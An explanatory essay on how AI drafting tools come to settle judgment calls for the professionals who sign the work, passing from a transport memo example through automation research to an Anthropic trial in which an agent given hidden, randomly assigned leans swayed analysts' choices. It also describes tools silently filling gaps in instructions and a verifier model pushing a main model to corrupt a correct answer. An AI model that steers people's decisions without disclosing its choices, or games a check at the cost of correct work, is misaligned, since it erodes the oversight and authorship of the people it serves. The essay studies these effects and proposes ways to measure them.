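# When AI moves from drafting to deciding: recognising and designing for the shift from assistance to authorship

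## What changes when an AI tool starts to choose

AI tools that draft text and run analyses are now common in research, medicine, law and administration. Most people describe them as assistants that write or calculate while a professional makes the decisions and signs the work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) spells out the assumption behind this description, that the expert still decides what to measure, how to read ambiguous evidence and what to do next. Whether that is true depends on what the tool is doing, which can change while the template, job titles and signature stay the same.

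Suppose a policy officer in a city transport department writes briefing memos to advise the director on a trial of night buses. In January, the officer writes the memo and pastes it into a chatbot, which fixes the grammar and shortens the sentences. In March, for the next memo, the officer uploads 200 consultation responses and asks for a summary. By June, the officer gives the chatbot a folder and a one-line instruction to write the memo. The chatbot returns two pages with some background, the passenger numbers, a sentence on risks and a recommendation to extend the trial. The officer changes two words and sends the memo to the director, who signs it as usual.

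The June memo contains choices that the officer never made. The folder held two sets of passenger numbers, one from the bus operator and one from a street survey, and the memo uses the operator's. It mentions that winter figures may be lower. It leaves out the operator's shortage of drivers, which was mentioned on page 31 of an attachment. It recommends an extension, though an equally sensible colleague might have asked for three more months of data.

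### Drafting, judgment calls and authorship

*Drafting* means putting into words what somebody has already settled. That was the chatbot's job in January.

A *judgment call* is a choice on which competent people could defend different options with the same evidence. Preferring the operator's count to the survey is a judgment call, but adding up the passenger numbers isn't, because anyone who gets a different total has made a mistake. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind Anthropic's article, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin call such choices underdetermined, meaning that the evidence supports more than one defensible answer and the choice depends on the prior beliefs and assumptions of whoever makes it. AI tools also favour some options over others, whatever the cause. The option a tool favours on a judgment call is its *lean*.

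A *decision* is the point at which one option becomes the basis for what happens next. It need not look like an event. Once the memo uses the operator's count, every later sentence rests on that count, although nobody held a meeting about it. (Statutes often define the word more narrowly, for purposes of their own.)

*Authorship* means being the one whose reasons settled the choices in a piece of work and who can answer for them. If the officer tells the tool to recommend an extension, to use the survey because the operator gains from high counts, and to flag the driver shortage, the officer is the author of the result, even if the tool wrote every sentence. But an officer who rewrites the whole June memo in a nicer style and leaves its choices alone is not the author of its recommendation. The June memo has no full author for the choice of which passenger numbers to use. The tool's output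 settled that choice, but a chatbot can't take responsibility for it in front of the director, and the officer can only reconstruct a reason afterwards.

The most important choices in such a memo are which uncertainty matters, which source to trust and which conclusion to accept. These choices reinforce each other. If the memo leaves out the driver shortage, the operator's numbers seem sufficient, and those numbers make an extension seem like the natural recommendation.

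The department's instructions got shorter, though nobody decided to hand any of this over. Passi and Singh (2026) make the point more generally in *The Oversight Fallacy*, writing that a user who gives a goal to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal. "Write the memo" leaves open nearly everything that the January request had fixed.

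### Four stages of automation

Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators met this problem decades before language models existed, and they stopped treating automation as all or nothing. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a scheme, still widely used, that sorts automation into four stages by the step of human thinking it takes over. The stages apply to a hospital ward as well as to the memo.

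| Stage | On a hospital ward | In the night-bus memo |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A monitor flags an abnormal reading | The tool searches the folder and pulls out passages |
| Analysing it | Software combines symptoms into a diagnosis | The tool summarises the responses and describes the trend |
| Selecting a decision | Software recommends a treatment | The tool recommends an extension |
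| Carrying it out | A pump delivers the drug | The tool words the memo and, if it has access, emails it |

Each stage can also be automated to different levels. At the decision stage, a system at a low level lists some options. At a higher level, it picks an option and acts on it unless a person vetoes it in time, and at the highest level it acts alone. The stages are fairly independent, so a ward could automate diagnosis completely and still leave treatment to the physician.

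January's grammar check belongs in the bottom row, because the officer had chosen the content and the tool helped carry out that choice. In the engineering literature, automation of a late stage usually builds on automation of the earlier ones. Office use of chatbots can start with the wording and work back to the evidence and the recommendation. This may be partly why the change is easy to miss, because the tool was already producing the final text when its role was harmless.

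A draft can also move between rows within a sentence. "Most respondents supported the service and some complained of noise" is analysis. "On balance the responses support an extension" moves into selection. An officer who had asked for a summary could easily get either, and nothing on the page would show who did the selecting. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a logical version of this problem. If two runs of a system leave the same record but differ in the fact that matters, no checker who reads only the record can be right about both. Their example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. They also mention a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The invention came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

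The same reasoning applies to who made a choice. Two identical copies of the June memo could have been produced in different ways. In one case, the officer compared both sets of passenger numbers and chose the operator's. In the other, the tool used the first file it opened. The director could tell them apart only with information from outside the memo, such as the prompts, the officer's notes or a conversation in the corridor.

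### When support reaches the choice itself

In 2014 a team from Berlin and the United States pooled 18 experiments to test whether it matters which row the tool has reached. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant a later stage, more stages or a higher level within a stage. The original papers seldom reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and computed Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. One measure was routine performance, meaning how well person and machine did together while the automation worked. Another was return-to-manual performance, meaning how well people did when the automation broke down completely and they had to take over by hand.

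More automation was associated with better routine performance (a tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments) but worse performance after a breakdown (−0.34 across nine). People also tended to be less aware of what the system was doing (−0.29), though several experiments showed no such effect. In six experiments that compared systems that analysed information with systems that selected the action, the associations were stronger, at 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team favoured the explanation that choosing an action keeps the situation in a person's mind, so someone who only receives the system's choice is less prepared to take over. They concluded that harm is most likely when automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions, and advised designers to keep people involved in that selection wherever having to take over manually is a serious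 concern.

The evidence behind that −0.90 is limited. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a complete breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin laboratory. The team made this comparison after the fact, while searching for patterns. A tau computed from ranks also shows an effect's direction and consistency but not its size.

In the first experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. One group worked by hand. A second group had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault. A third group's aid also listed the right repairs, and a fourth group's aid carried them out once the student confirmed them. Trouble with returning to manual control emerged in the fourth group, which had the most automated aid. The experiment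 supports the broad claim that people have more trouble losing an aid that did more for them, but it doesn't show that the trouble starts when an aid goes from diagnosing faults to recommending repairs.

An aid can also keep running but give wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues expected the more automated aids to mislead people more in this case, but found that the tendency to rely on an aid uncritically did not depend on its degree of automation. They also describe an earlier study that did find a difference. Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right. When they were wrong, both left pilots worse off than having no aid, and the one that made recommendations did more harm. Together, these results suggest that a recommendation is riskier than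 an analysis alone, but that an analysis can still mislead, so the March summary could have misled the officer too.

### How far this carries over to language models

The numbers almost certainly don't carry over to judgment calls. In the capsule, a valve either leaks or doesn't, and a student could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, but no reading can settle whether to extend a night-bus trial. As Herdagdelen and colleagues point out, research on over-reliance normally assumes there is a right answer. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject good advice. Those labels are hard to apply to a judgment call with two defensible options.

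Chatbots also fail less visibly than control-room aids. When an aid stops working, the operator knows, but a chatbot that has missed page 31 still produces two fluent pages. The experiments with wrong advice are therefore a better guide to office work than those with breakdowns, and it was the wrong-advice experiments that gave mixed results on moving from analysis to selection. An engineer builds an aid for a particular stage, whereas a chatbot's user can move it to another stage by rewording a request, perhaps without noticing.

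The mechanism plausibly does carry over. Someone who has worked through the options knows things about the problem that someone who has read a recommendation doesn't, and there is no obvious reason this should hold for valves but not for bus routes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go much further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that current agent designs impede human oversight and that extended use of AI erodes the abilities oversight needs. Theirs is a position paper that applies the older automation research to agents, so it doesn't test whether that research applies.

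Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, are more reserved. They note that most studies of people who consult chatbots about health, law or money measure intentions, adoption or self-reported use, and few observe anyone relying on the answer in an important decision. They add that people sometimes reject automated advice, especially after seeing it go wrong. More direct evidence has begun to appear, notably from Anthropic's trial of expert analysts, who went with the agent's randomly assigned lean 86% of the time. It is fair to use the older experiments as a guide to where to look first, which is the point where a tool stops describing the evidence and starts picking an option.

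### Formal and real authority

The stages describe what the tool does but leave out the director, who signed all three memos and whose position seems not to have changed. Economists distinguish *formal authority*, the recognised right to make or approve a decision, from *real authority*, which is effective control over what is decided, whoever signs.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole introduced the distinction between formal and real authority in 1997 with a model of a superior and a subordinate choosing among several projects. Some projects are bad enough that picking at random would be worse than doing nothing. Each person tries to find out which project is good. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and both probabilities rise with effort. If the superior finds out, they pick the project they like best. If only the subordinate finds out, and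 their interests are close enough, the superior does best to approve the subordinate's proposal. The subordinate therefore determines the choice with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, although the superior keeps formal authority. If the director works out the best option for one memo in five, and the officer always does, the officer has real authority over 80% of the memos.

Superiors in the model have limited time, so approving a well-informed proposal is often sensible rather than negligent. But real authority belongs to whoever has the knowledge, and superiors don't regain it by signing off.

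In November 2026 the management scholar Nicolai Foss applied the pair to AI agents in an essay, "The Illusion of 'a Human in the Loop'?". As Heil (2026) relates in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, Foss starts from a familiar situation in which a manager formally approves an investment, but the analyst who gathered and interpreted the information decides in practice. Foss then replaces the analyst with an AI agent, which "can exercise substantial influence over a decision without formally making that decision." On this account, the person who approves keeps real oversight only with enough expertise to see what would make a recommendation questionable, enough independence to consider alternatives to the AI's framing, and enough time, information and freedom from pressure to be able to refuse.

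Foss grants that AI agents are not subordinates with incentives in the usual sense. The analogy is also inexact in another way, which probably leads it to understate the problem. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate makes a useful proposal only after finding something out, so the superior can infer from a proposal that someone has looked into the question. A chatbot will write a recommendation from little evidence as readily as from a lot. The director who gets the June memo can no longer infer from its existence that anyone has weighed the evidence.

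This also shows what changed between January and June. The director had relied on someone else's judgment all along, but in January that person was an officer down the hall who knew about the street survey and could explain why the memo didn't use it.

Similar arrangements are common. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader lists a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves the final decision after a system has determined which candidates or suppliers come first and which are left out. Software development is further along. Li and colleagues note Google's report that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. The engineers have formal authority over every line, but their real authority depends on how much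 they understand before they approve, which the percentage doesn't measure.

### Automation bias and deferral

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in 1996, and experimenters usually detect it by planting an error. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier studies with simulated life-support systems, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them hadn't verified it properly. Only a minority of the people who had opened every reading they needed made the mistake.

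The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that telling people to check isn't enough. Some people skip the check, some discount a reading that contradicts the aid, and some open the right reading but fail to take it in. This last failure is a problem for any organisation that treats an opened document as proof of review. People can also check the wrong thing. Heil describes a workshop in which users confirmed that an AI answer had sources but never asked whether anyone had updated those sources that year.

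*Deferral*, a more neutral term, means adopting the AI's choice without settling the question oneself. An officer defers by leaving the operator's numbers in because they were already there, but not by hearing the case for them, thinking about the survey and coming round to the tool's view. The two look the same from outside. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno draw a similar line with their term "AI delegation". Asking a chatbot for background information need not count as delegation, but accepting its answer as the basis for action, with little verification or comparison, may.

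Automation bias is a fault by definition, because the definition includes the words "too little", but deferral may be reasonable. People defer to doctors, surveyors and tax advisers, and would be worse off if they didn't. Foss observes that an AI may steer people towards better assumptions or catch errors they would have missed, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that AI advice can reach people who have no affordable expert to ask. Deferring to an AI has to be compared with what those people would otherwise have done, which isn't always good.

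The law professor Thomas Smith considers the hardest case in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). In this case, the machine's advice is reliably better than one's own, so each decision to defer is often rational. Smith worries that over a career, and in institutions that demand a justification only from those who depart from the recommendation, these sound decisions may together erode the abilities that human control depends on. Urging people to try harder won't fix this, because they weren't deferring out of laziness or timidity.

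Smith's premise requires a machine that is *reliably better*, and we can only establish that by scoring its answers. We can score an aid that diagnoses faulty valves, because we eventually find out whether its diagnosis was right. Many judgment calls can't be scored this way, so the argument from accuracy doesn't apply to them. Someone who defers to the tool on these calls lets its priorities replace their own. Sometimes this does no harm. If the officer doesn't care which of two reasonable date ranges the chart covers, accepting the tool's choice saves ten minutes. But the officer would presumably have wanted to see the question of whether to promise the city night buses that may have no drivers.

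## Finding the choices in a piece of work and testing who makes them

The officer can object to the tool's choice of passenger numbers only after noticing that there was a choice, which is difficult to see in finished work. The June memo gives one figure in an ordinary sentence, and checking that figure for mistakes won't reveal that the tool could have used another. Finding such choices takes a separate search, which is easier to do in the steps that produced the memo than in the memo itself.

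### Listing the steps

The first step is to list, in order, what happened between the request and the result. For the June memo, the tool opened some of the files, took passenger numbers from one of them, picked which problems to mention, recommended an extension and worded the text. Most of this isn't in the memo, so the officer needs the prompts, the tool's log of what it opened and any code it ran. Steps that nobody can reconstruct still go on the list, with a question mark.

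For each step, ask what else a competent person could have done, whether that would have changed the result, and who settled it.

The alternative should be something specific that a colleague might defend, such as using the street survey. If there isn't one, the step is a calculation or a transcription, and the officer only needs to check it for errors. Someone who has just read the tool's version will find it hard to think of alternatives, so it helps to describe the step to a colleague who hasn't seen the memo and ask what they would do. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests giving an AI assistant standing instructions to state its choices and explain why the analyst might choose differently. This saves time, but the tool may not report a choice it treated as obvious, such as using the operator's count.

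Steps that look routine belong on the list too. Many research teams analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and their estimates varied. Borjas and Breznau later found that the researchers' prior beliefs about the question were a major reason. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) recounts that those beliefs influenced the published estimates through eight choices, including how to scale the outcome, whether to measure the stock or flow of immigrants, which countries to include and which survey years to use.

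The same paper then gave two AI coding agents an anti-immigration belief in their prompts. Their average estimates hardly changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, and the choices that did shift went in different directions from those of researchers who held the belief. Telling a tool your opinion therefore doesn't necessarily make its choices yours. If the officer writes "I have doubts about this extension" in the prompt, those doubts may not affect the tool's choice of passenger numbers.

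Redoing the work with an alternative shows whether it would change the result. But changing one choice at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. Suppose the city will extend the trial if the buses carry at least 300 passengers a night, and the tool's analysis gives 360. Using the street survey lowers the figure by 40, and so does leaving out two festival weekends. Either change alone gives 320, which is still enough, but both together give 280. Four choices with two options each make 16 combinations, and if the work is code, an agent can usually run them all quickly.

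A reviewer can establish who settled a choice by finding where the option first appears. If the officer's prompt named the operator's count before the tool had produced anything, the officer settled it. If the count first appears in the tool's draft, with no sign that anyone opened the survey, the tool's output settled it. Sometimes a house template settled it. The best evidence is a dated note of the officer's own view, written before the prompt. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article, recommends such a note for a different reason, to keep the tool from setting the starting point.

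### A checklist for steps that leave no trace

People tend to list the steps they can see in the output, but an agent makes many choices that never appear there. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies ten high-level decisions that govern how an agent's work proceeds, across planning, execution, feedback and control. It examines which of these a large language model could hand over to Jev, a specialised model that picks among a few fixed answers. An agent faces much the same decisions when it works for a person, so the list is also useful as a set of prompts for finding choices that the output doesn't show.

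| Decision in the list | What to ask about the June memo |
|---|---|
| Choosing a strategy | Did the tool summarise the reports or recalculate from the raw counts? |
| Keeping or changing the plan | After finding two sets of passenger numbers, did it stop to compare them? |
| Interpreting the task | Did "write the memo" call for a recommendation at all? |
| Deciding whether to use a tool | Did it compute the trend with code or estimate it from the text? |
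| Selecting a tool | Did it search the folder for keywords or read each file in full? |
| Choosing what to look at next | Did it open the operator's report or the survey first? |
| Judging whether the evidence is sufficient | Did it stop before it reached the attachments? |
| Verifying the result | Did it check only the sums, or also whether the memo answers the director's question? |
| Recovering from failure | If a scanned page wouldn't open, did it retry, skip the page or report it? |
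| Stopping or escalating | Could it have asked about the drivers before delivering the memo? |

Even verification depends on somebody's idea of what counts as correct. Wu and colleagues describe a spreadsheet task that required certain cells to stay blank. Jev, the verifier, rejected the finished sheet because of those blanks. The main model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then filled them with the word "Keep", which spoiled a correct answer. Across 280 such tasks, adding Jev's verification lowered the main model's success rate from 87.9% to 81.1%.

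The checklist is weak at separating choices about content. A reviewer could count what to measure, whom to include and how to weight them as a single choice, labelled "choosing a strategy". It therefore helps to go through the result again and ask what each figure counts, whom it covers and what it is compared with, and then what the tool left out of the result as a whole.

A list of the choices in a two-page memo can easily run to thirty entries, most of them harmless. An entry needs a closer look only if a competent person could have chosen differently, a different choice would have changed the result, and the tool made the choice. In the June memo, these entries are probably the passenger numbers, the omission of the drivers and the recommendation.

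### A trial that set the agent's preferences by coin flip

The record of who made each choice is the least reliable part of any such list, because it depends on traces and memory. Herdagdelen and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the AI's preferences themselves. If the option a tool favours is picked at random, and people tend to choose that option, then the tool influenced their choices, whether or not anyone remembers it doing so.

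新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes an Anthropic experiment with 61 professional data analysts. All of them worked in Python or R and had passed a test on causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what an intervention changed. Fifty used the coding agent Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.8 for the task. The other 11 chose to work without AI and served as a reference group. Of the 50, 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

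The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields, which offered its members a voluntary advisory service. About 40% had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether to roll out the service or discontinue it. Its standard was a rise in farm productivity of roughly 3% to 4%, but it didn't define productivity. Each analyst received observational data, meaning records of what farms had done rather than experimental results, and submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation. To produce these, each analyst had to make four analytical choices.

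| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted comparison of levels |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

A competent analyst could defend either side of each row. Difference-in-differences compares how much enrolled farms changed with how much the others changed. This helps if the better farms were the ones that enrolled, but it assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the service. An adjusted comparison of levels doesn't need that assumption, but the data must include whatever else made the two groups differ. An estimate for enrolled farms alone measures what the service did for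 the people who joined, while an estimate for all members comes closer to what a roll-out would do but requires guessing about farms that never tried it. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, as much as the board's threshold.

A coin flip set which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each row of the table. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know the agent had an assigned view.

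### The flip rate

A simple way to score the trial is to count how often people chose the option their agent favoured. On the four analytical choices, they did so 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The more informative measure is the flip rate. Call the two options A and B, and write P(A | A) for the share of people who choose A when the tool favours A, and P(A | B) for the share who choose A when the tool favours B. Then:

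flip rate = P(A | A) − P(A | B)

The flip rate is zero if the tool's lean makes no difference, because the two shares are then equal, and 100 percentage points if everyone follows the tool. Herdagdelen and colleagues measured an average flip rate of 72 percentage points across the four analytical choices (p < 0.001).

The 86% and the 72 points are the same finding. With a fair coin, the tool favours A half the time and B half the time, so:

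agreement = ½ × P(A | A) + ½ × P(B | B)

Everyone who doesn't choose A chooses B, so P(B | B) equals 1 − P(A | B). Putting that in gives:

agreement = ½ + ½ × [P(A | A) − P(A | B)] = ½ + ½ × flip rate

With a flip rate of 0.72, agreement is 0.50 + 0.36, or 86%.

Assume that nobody picks an option just because the agent leaned the other way. Then in 72 of every 100 choices, the analyst would have chosen whichever option the agent leaned towards. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless, and the coin matched that option by chance half the time, or in 14 choices. Adding the 72 and the 14 gives the 86 choices that matched the coin.

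The flip rate describes a group, so it can't identify which choices the agent settled. An analyst who used yield per hectare might have used it even if the coin had landed the other way, and nobody can observe what that analyst would have done in that case.

The flip rate also doesn't distinguish persuasion from deferral. Someone who weighed the agent's argument and was convinced affects it as much as someone who just pressed Enter. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open which happened more often, but some of the evidence points to deferral. KIberblick reports that in 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77% of them, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet.

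Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against them, compared with about 7% when it agreed with them (a difference of 53 points, p < 0.001). Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence, though a study of 50 people could have detected only a large difference.

新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, who calls the result a classic case of subliminal manipulation. This seems too strong, because the agent argued openly and, according to the researchers, its influence came from "making the case for only one option". The analysts couldn't see the coin, however. Even honest persuasion isn't very reassuring here, since a competent case for either option can succeed, and the result then depends on which case people happen to hear. Having the agent argue both sides is one possible remedy.

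### How the choices reached the recommendation

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, moving recommendations by 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean did nothing, a gap at least that large would turn up about 7% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% standard. Taken alone, this would suggest that the analysts gave away the technical choices but kept the decision that mattered.

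The leans on the four technical choices suggest otherwise. In an exploratory analysis, the leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The analysis excluded people who recommended the compromise of a one-year trial. The leans probably predict so well because each choice moves the estimate by several points, so the four together often decide whether it falls above or below 3% to 4%, and the recommendation more or less follows from that. An analyst could therefore make the recommendation without any help and still be relying on an estimate that four coin flips had largely determined.

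An exploratory analysis deserves less trust than one the researchers committed to in advance, and the 82% result needs to be replicated on another task. But the same thing could easily happen to the night-bus memo. The officer could delete the tool's recommendation, think hard and write a new one. If the new one still rested on the operator's passenger numbers, it would probably recommend an extension.

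The analysts may also have sometimes recommended policies that didn't fit their own estimates. The agent's lean raised the chance of this by an estimated 23 percentage points, but the result was uncertain (p = 0.110).

### Why agreement and explanations can't show who decided

Most organisations can't run randomised tests on their everyday work. They can look at how often staff accept the tool's suggestions, what staff say about it and the reasons written in the file, but none of these can establish who made a choice.

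Agreement with a tool is a poor measure of its influence because it includes people who would have made the same choice anyway. Suppose 90% of transport officers would use the operator's count without the tool, and the tool always recommends it. Agreement is 90%, although the tool has changed nothing. Now suppose only 20% would have used the count, and the tool's recommendation raises that to 90%. Agreement is still 90%, but the tool has changed most of the choices. The formula linking agreement to the flip rate holds only when the tool leans towards each option equally often, which an ordinary tool doesn't do.

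Asking people doesn't work well either. After the task, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, though they recalled most of their decisions accurately. Nobody suspected that the agent's position was assigned, and those who had followed it every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else. A manager couldn't have identified them by their confidence or memory.

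The 52% is less damning than it sounds, though, because the question was about the recommendation, which the agent had little direct effect on. An analyst who took an estimate of 2%, compared it with the board's threshold and advised closing the service did make that recommendation. The rating misleads only if someone takes it to cover the choices that produced the 2%.

People could not reliably report what influenced their decisions long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave students and estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the estate agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as much as the students. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional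 judgment.

Written reasons may not show who made a choice, even when they show that the writer understands it. When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A reader of these explanations would learn why yield per hectare was a sensible measure, but not that the same analyst might have written an equally good paragraph for the opposite option.

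It would be unfair to call this concealment, because people who are asked why they chose a method normally give the case for it and needn't say where they first heard it. A repeated argument also doesn't prove that the agent supplied it, since some arguments for yield per hectare would occur to anyone who favoured that measure. Written reasons can show that a person is able to defend a choice, which is part of authorship, but not that those reasons settled it.

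A prompt, a log or a note made beforehand is therefore better evidence for the list of steps than an officer's later answer. An officer asked in July who chose the operator's count will probably answer in good faith, but may well be wrong.

### How far the trial can be trusted

The agent in the trial was instructed to argue for one side. The 72 points therefore measure how far a one-sided agent can move analysts, and an ordinary assistant that mentions its preference in passing might move them less. KIberblick reports that in a supplementary test without those instructions, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. So the ordinary tool also has consistent preferences, but the test didn't measure how strongly it presses them on people.

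Given the 91% figure, a second run of the tool will usually make the same choices, so it is a poor way for anyone listing choices to find alternatives. For the same reason, five departments that reach the same conclusion with the same model may have little more evidence than one department. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news article, reports that the researchers warned of such a false consensus.

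The trial used one task with synthetic data, and its participants knew the methods but not farming. An agricultural economist who has spent years arguing about yield per hectare might be harder to persuade. Nearly a third of the analysts had no more than two years' experience in analysis, so headlines about top experts overstate their expertise. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering a plan before seeing any results stops researchers from picking whichever analysis looks best, and the delay weakens that protection. The delay matters more for the borderline results than for the 72-point gap, because it's hard to see how any reasonable choice of analysis could produce a gap that large if there were no real effect.

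The analysts wouldn't necessarily have done better without AI. About six of the 11 who worked without it (55%) produced an analysis with a serious flaw in its method or code, against about three of the 50 who used it (6%). The group without AI was also slower, taking a median of 90 minutes against 65. The gap in serious flaws is unlikely to be luck, but the comparison wasn't randomised. The 11 had chosen to work without AI, and they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their code. Still, an organisation that banned AI to protect its staff's authorship might get more flawed analyses.

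It also shows that a tool can both reduce errors and take over the choices. A reviewer who checked only for errors would have been satisfied with nearly all of the AI-assisted analyses.

### Running a small version in an organisation

An organisation can measure its own flip rate without tricking its staff. (Planting errors in the tool's output is a different test, because it measures whether people catch mistakes.)

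The exercises use closed or invented cases, so that none affects a real patient, client or bus route. For each case, the organiser picks one judgment call and has two colleagues who won't take part write a short defence of each option. If they can't defend both, the organiser drops the case. The organiser then writes two sets of instructions for the tool that differ only in the option it favours. As in the trial, both sets require the tool to argue honestly, invent nothing and give way to clear evidence.

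Keeping everything else identical makes it possible to tell which change caused a difference. In one of the comparisons by Wu and colleagues, a model answered 20 of 133 questions correctly with a basic workflow. It got 28 with an added step that recomputed the answer in code, and 29 with a verification step on top, whichever model did the verifying. Someone who compared only the 20 and the 29 might have credited the verifier with an improvement that came mostly from the recomputing. Similarly, if the version that favours the survey also writes longer memos, the test can't separate the effect of that preference from the effect of length.

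Next, the organiser shuffles equal numbers of cards marked A and B and deals one to each exercise, creating two groups of equal size, which statisticians call arms. The organiser tells staff beforehand that a random draw sets the tool's preference in some exercises, and asks for their agreement. Staff don't learn which exercises or which way until the test is over, when the organiser tells them everything. The organiser reports results only for staff as a group and keeps them out of appraisals, because if staff suspect they are being graded, the test will mostly measure how they behave when graded.

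People who have been warned that the tool's preference may be random will probably examine it more closely than usual, so the open version is likely to understate the flip rate. A high flip rate despite the warning is therefore strong evidence.

A department that would rather not steer its tool can randomise when staff see its output. In a random half of cases, staff record their choice before the tool responds, and in the other half they work as usual. The difference in how often they choose the tool's usual option shows how much its ordinary lean affects their choices. This difference will often be smaller than the flip rate, because some people would have picked the usual option anyway, but it tests the tool as staff use it.

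For the coin-flip version, a standard formula gives the number of choices needed in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share who choose option A when the tool favours A, and p₂ is the share who choose it when the tool favours B. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. Suppose the organisation wants to detect a flip rate of 30 points. A choice that would otherwise split evenly needs the largest sample, and in that case p₁ is 0.65 and p₂ is 0.35. Then n = 7.84 × 0.455 ÷ 0.09 = 39.6, which rounds up to 40 choices in each arm, or 80 in all. Smaller effects need many more choices, with 95 in each arm to detect 20 points and 389 to detect 10.

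Those 80 choices have to be independent, but four choices by one officer are not, because someone who defers once is likely to defer again. If a single card sets the lean for everything an officer does, the usual correction multiplies the number of choices needed by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of choices per person and ρ is how strongly one person's choices resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With four choices each and a ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6, so the test needs 128 choices, 64 in each arm, from a total of 32 officers. Dealing a new card for every choice usually loses less statistical power, and it also prevents staff from learning which way their copy of the tool leans.

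Although the participants will be whoever was available, random assignment justifies statistical inference without a random sample of people, as Vanhove (2026) explains in *On the justification of sampling-based statistics in randomised experiments*. The simplest method is to calculate the flip rate, then reshuffle the A and B labels many times on a computer while keeping everyone's choices the same, and count how often the reshuffled data give a flip rate at least as high. With eight choices, four labelled A and four labelled B, there are 70 ways to assign the labels. If all eight choices followed the tool, only one of those 70 assignments would give a flip rate of 100 points, so the probability of seeing it by chance is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%.

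Vanhove also notes that random assignment and random sampling support inferences of different scope. Without a random sample, the result applies to the people who took part and the cases they worked on. A flip rate from twenty volunteers in the transport department doesn't automatically hold for the housing department, or for next year's model.

Low flip rates need the most careful interpretation. With 40 choices in each arm, a flip rate of 15 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about −7 to 37. Staff may be making their own judgment calls, or the tool may be settling a third of them, and the department would need a larger test to find out which.

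## When the tool decides which uncertainty matters

A flip-rate test starts from a choice that somebody has already found. Many choices begin as gaps in the instructions that the writer may not know are there. For example, an officer who hasn't read the whole folder won't know to say which of the two passenger counts to use.

A tool that finds this gap can ask the officer, who then makes the judgment call about which count to use. It can pick one and say so, for instance by noting that the memo uses the operator's count of 360 passengers a night and that the street survey would give 320, so that the officer can overrule it. Or it can just write "360", and the officer never learns that there was a choice to make.

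Readers tend to treat anything a memo states without a caveat as settled, so a tool that fills a gap without saying so also decides that the reader needn't worry about it. The June memo's one caveat, about lower winter figures, may make this worse. A director who reads it will probably assume that somebody reviewed the risks and found winter to be the important one, although a shortage of drivers could stop the buses altogether.

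### How often tools ask

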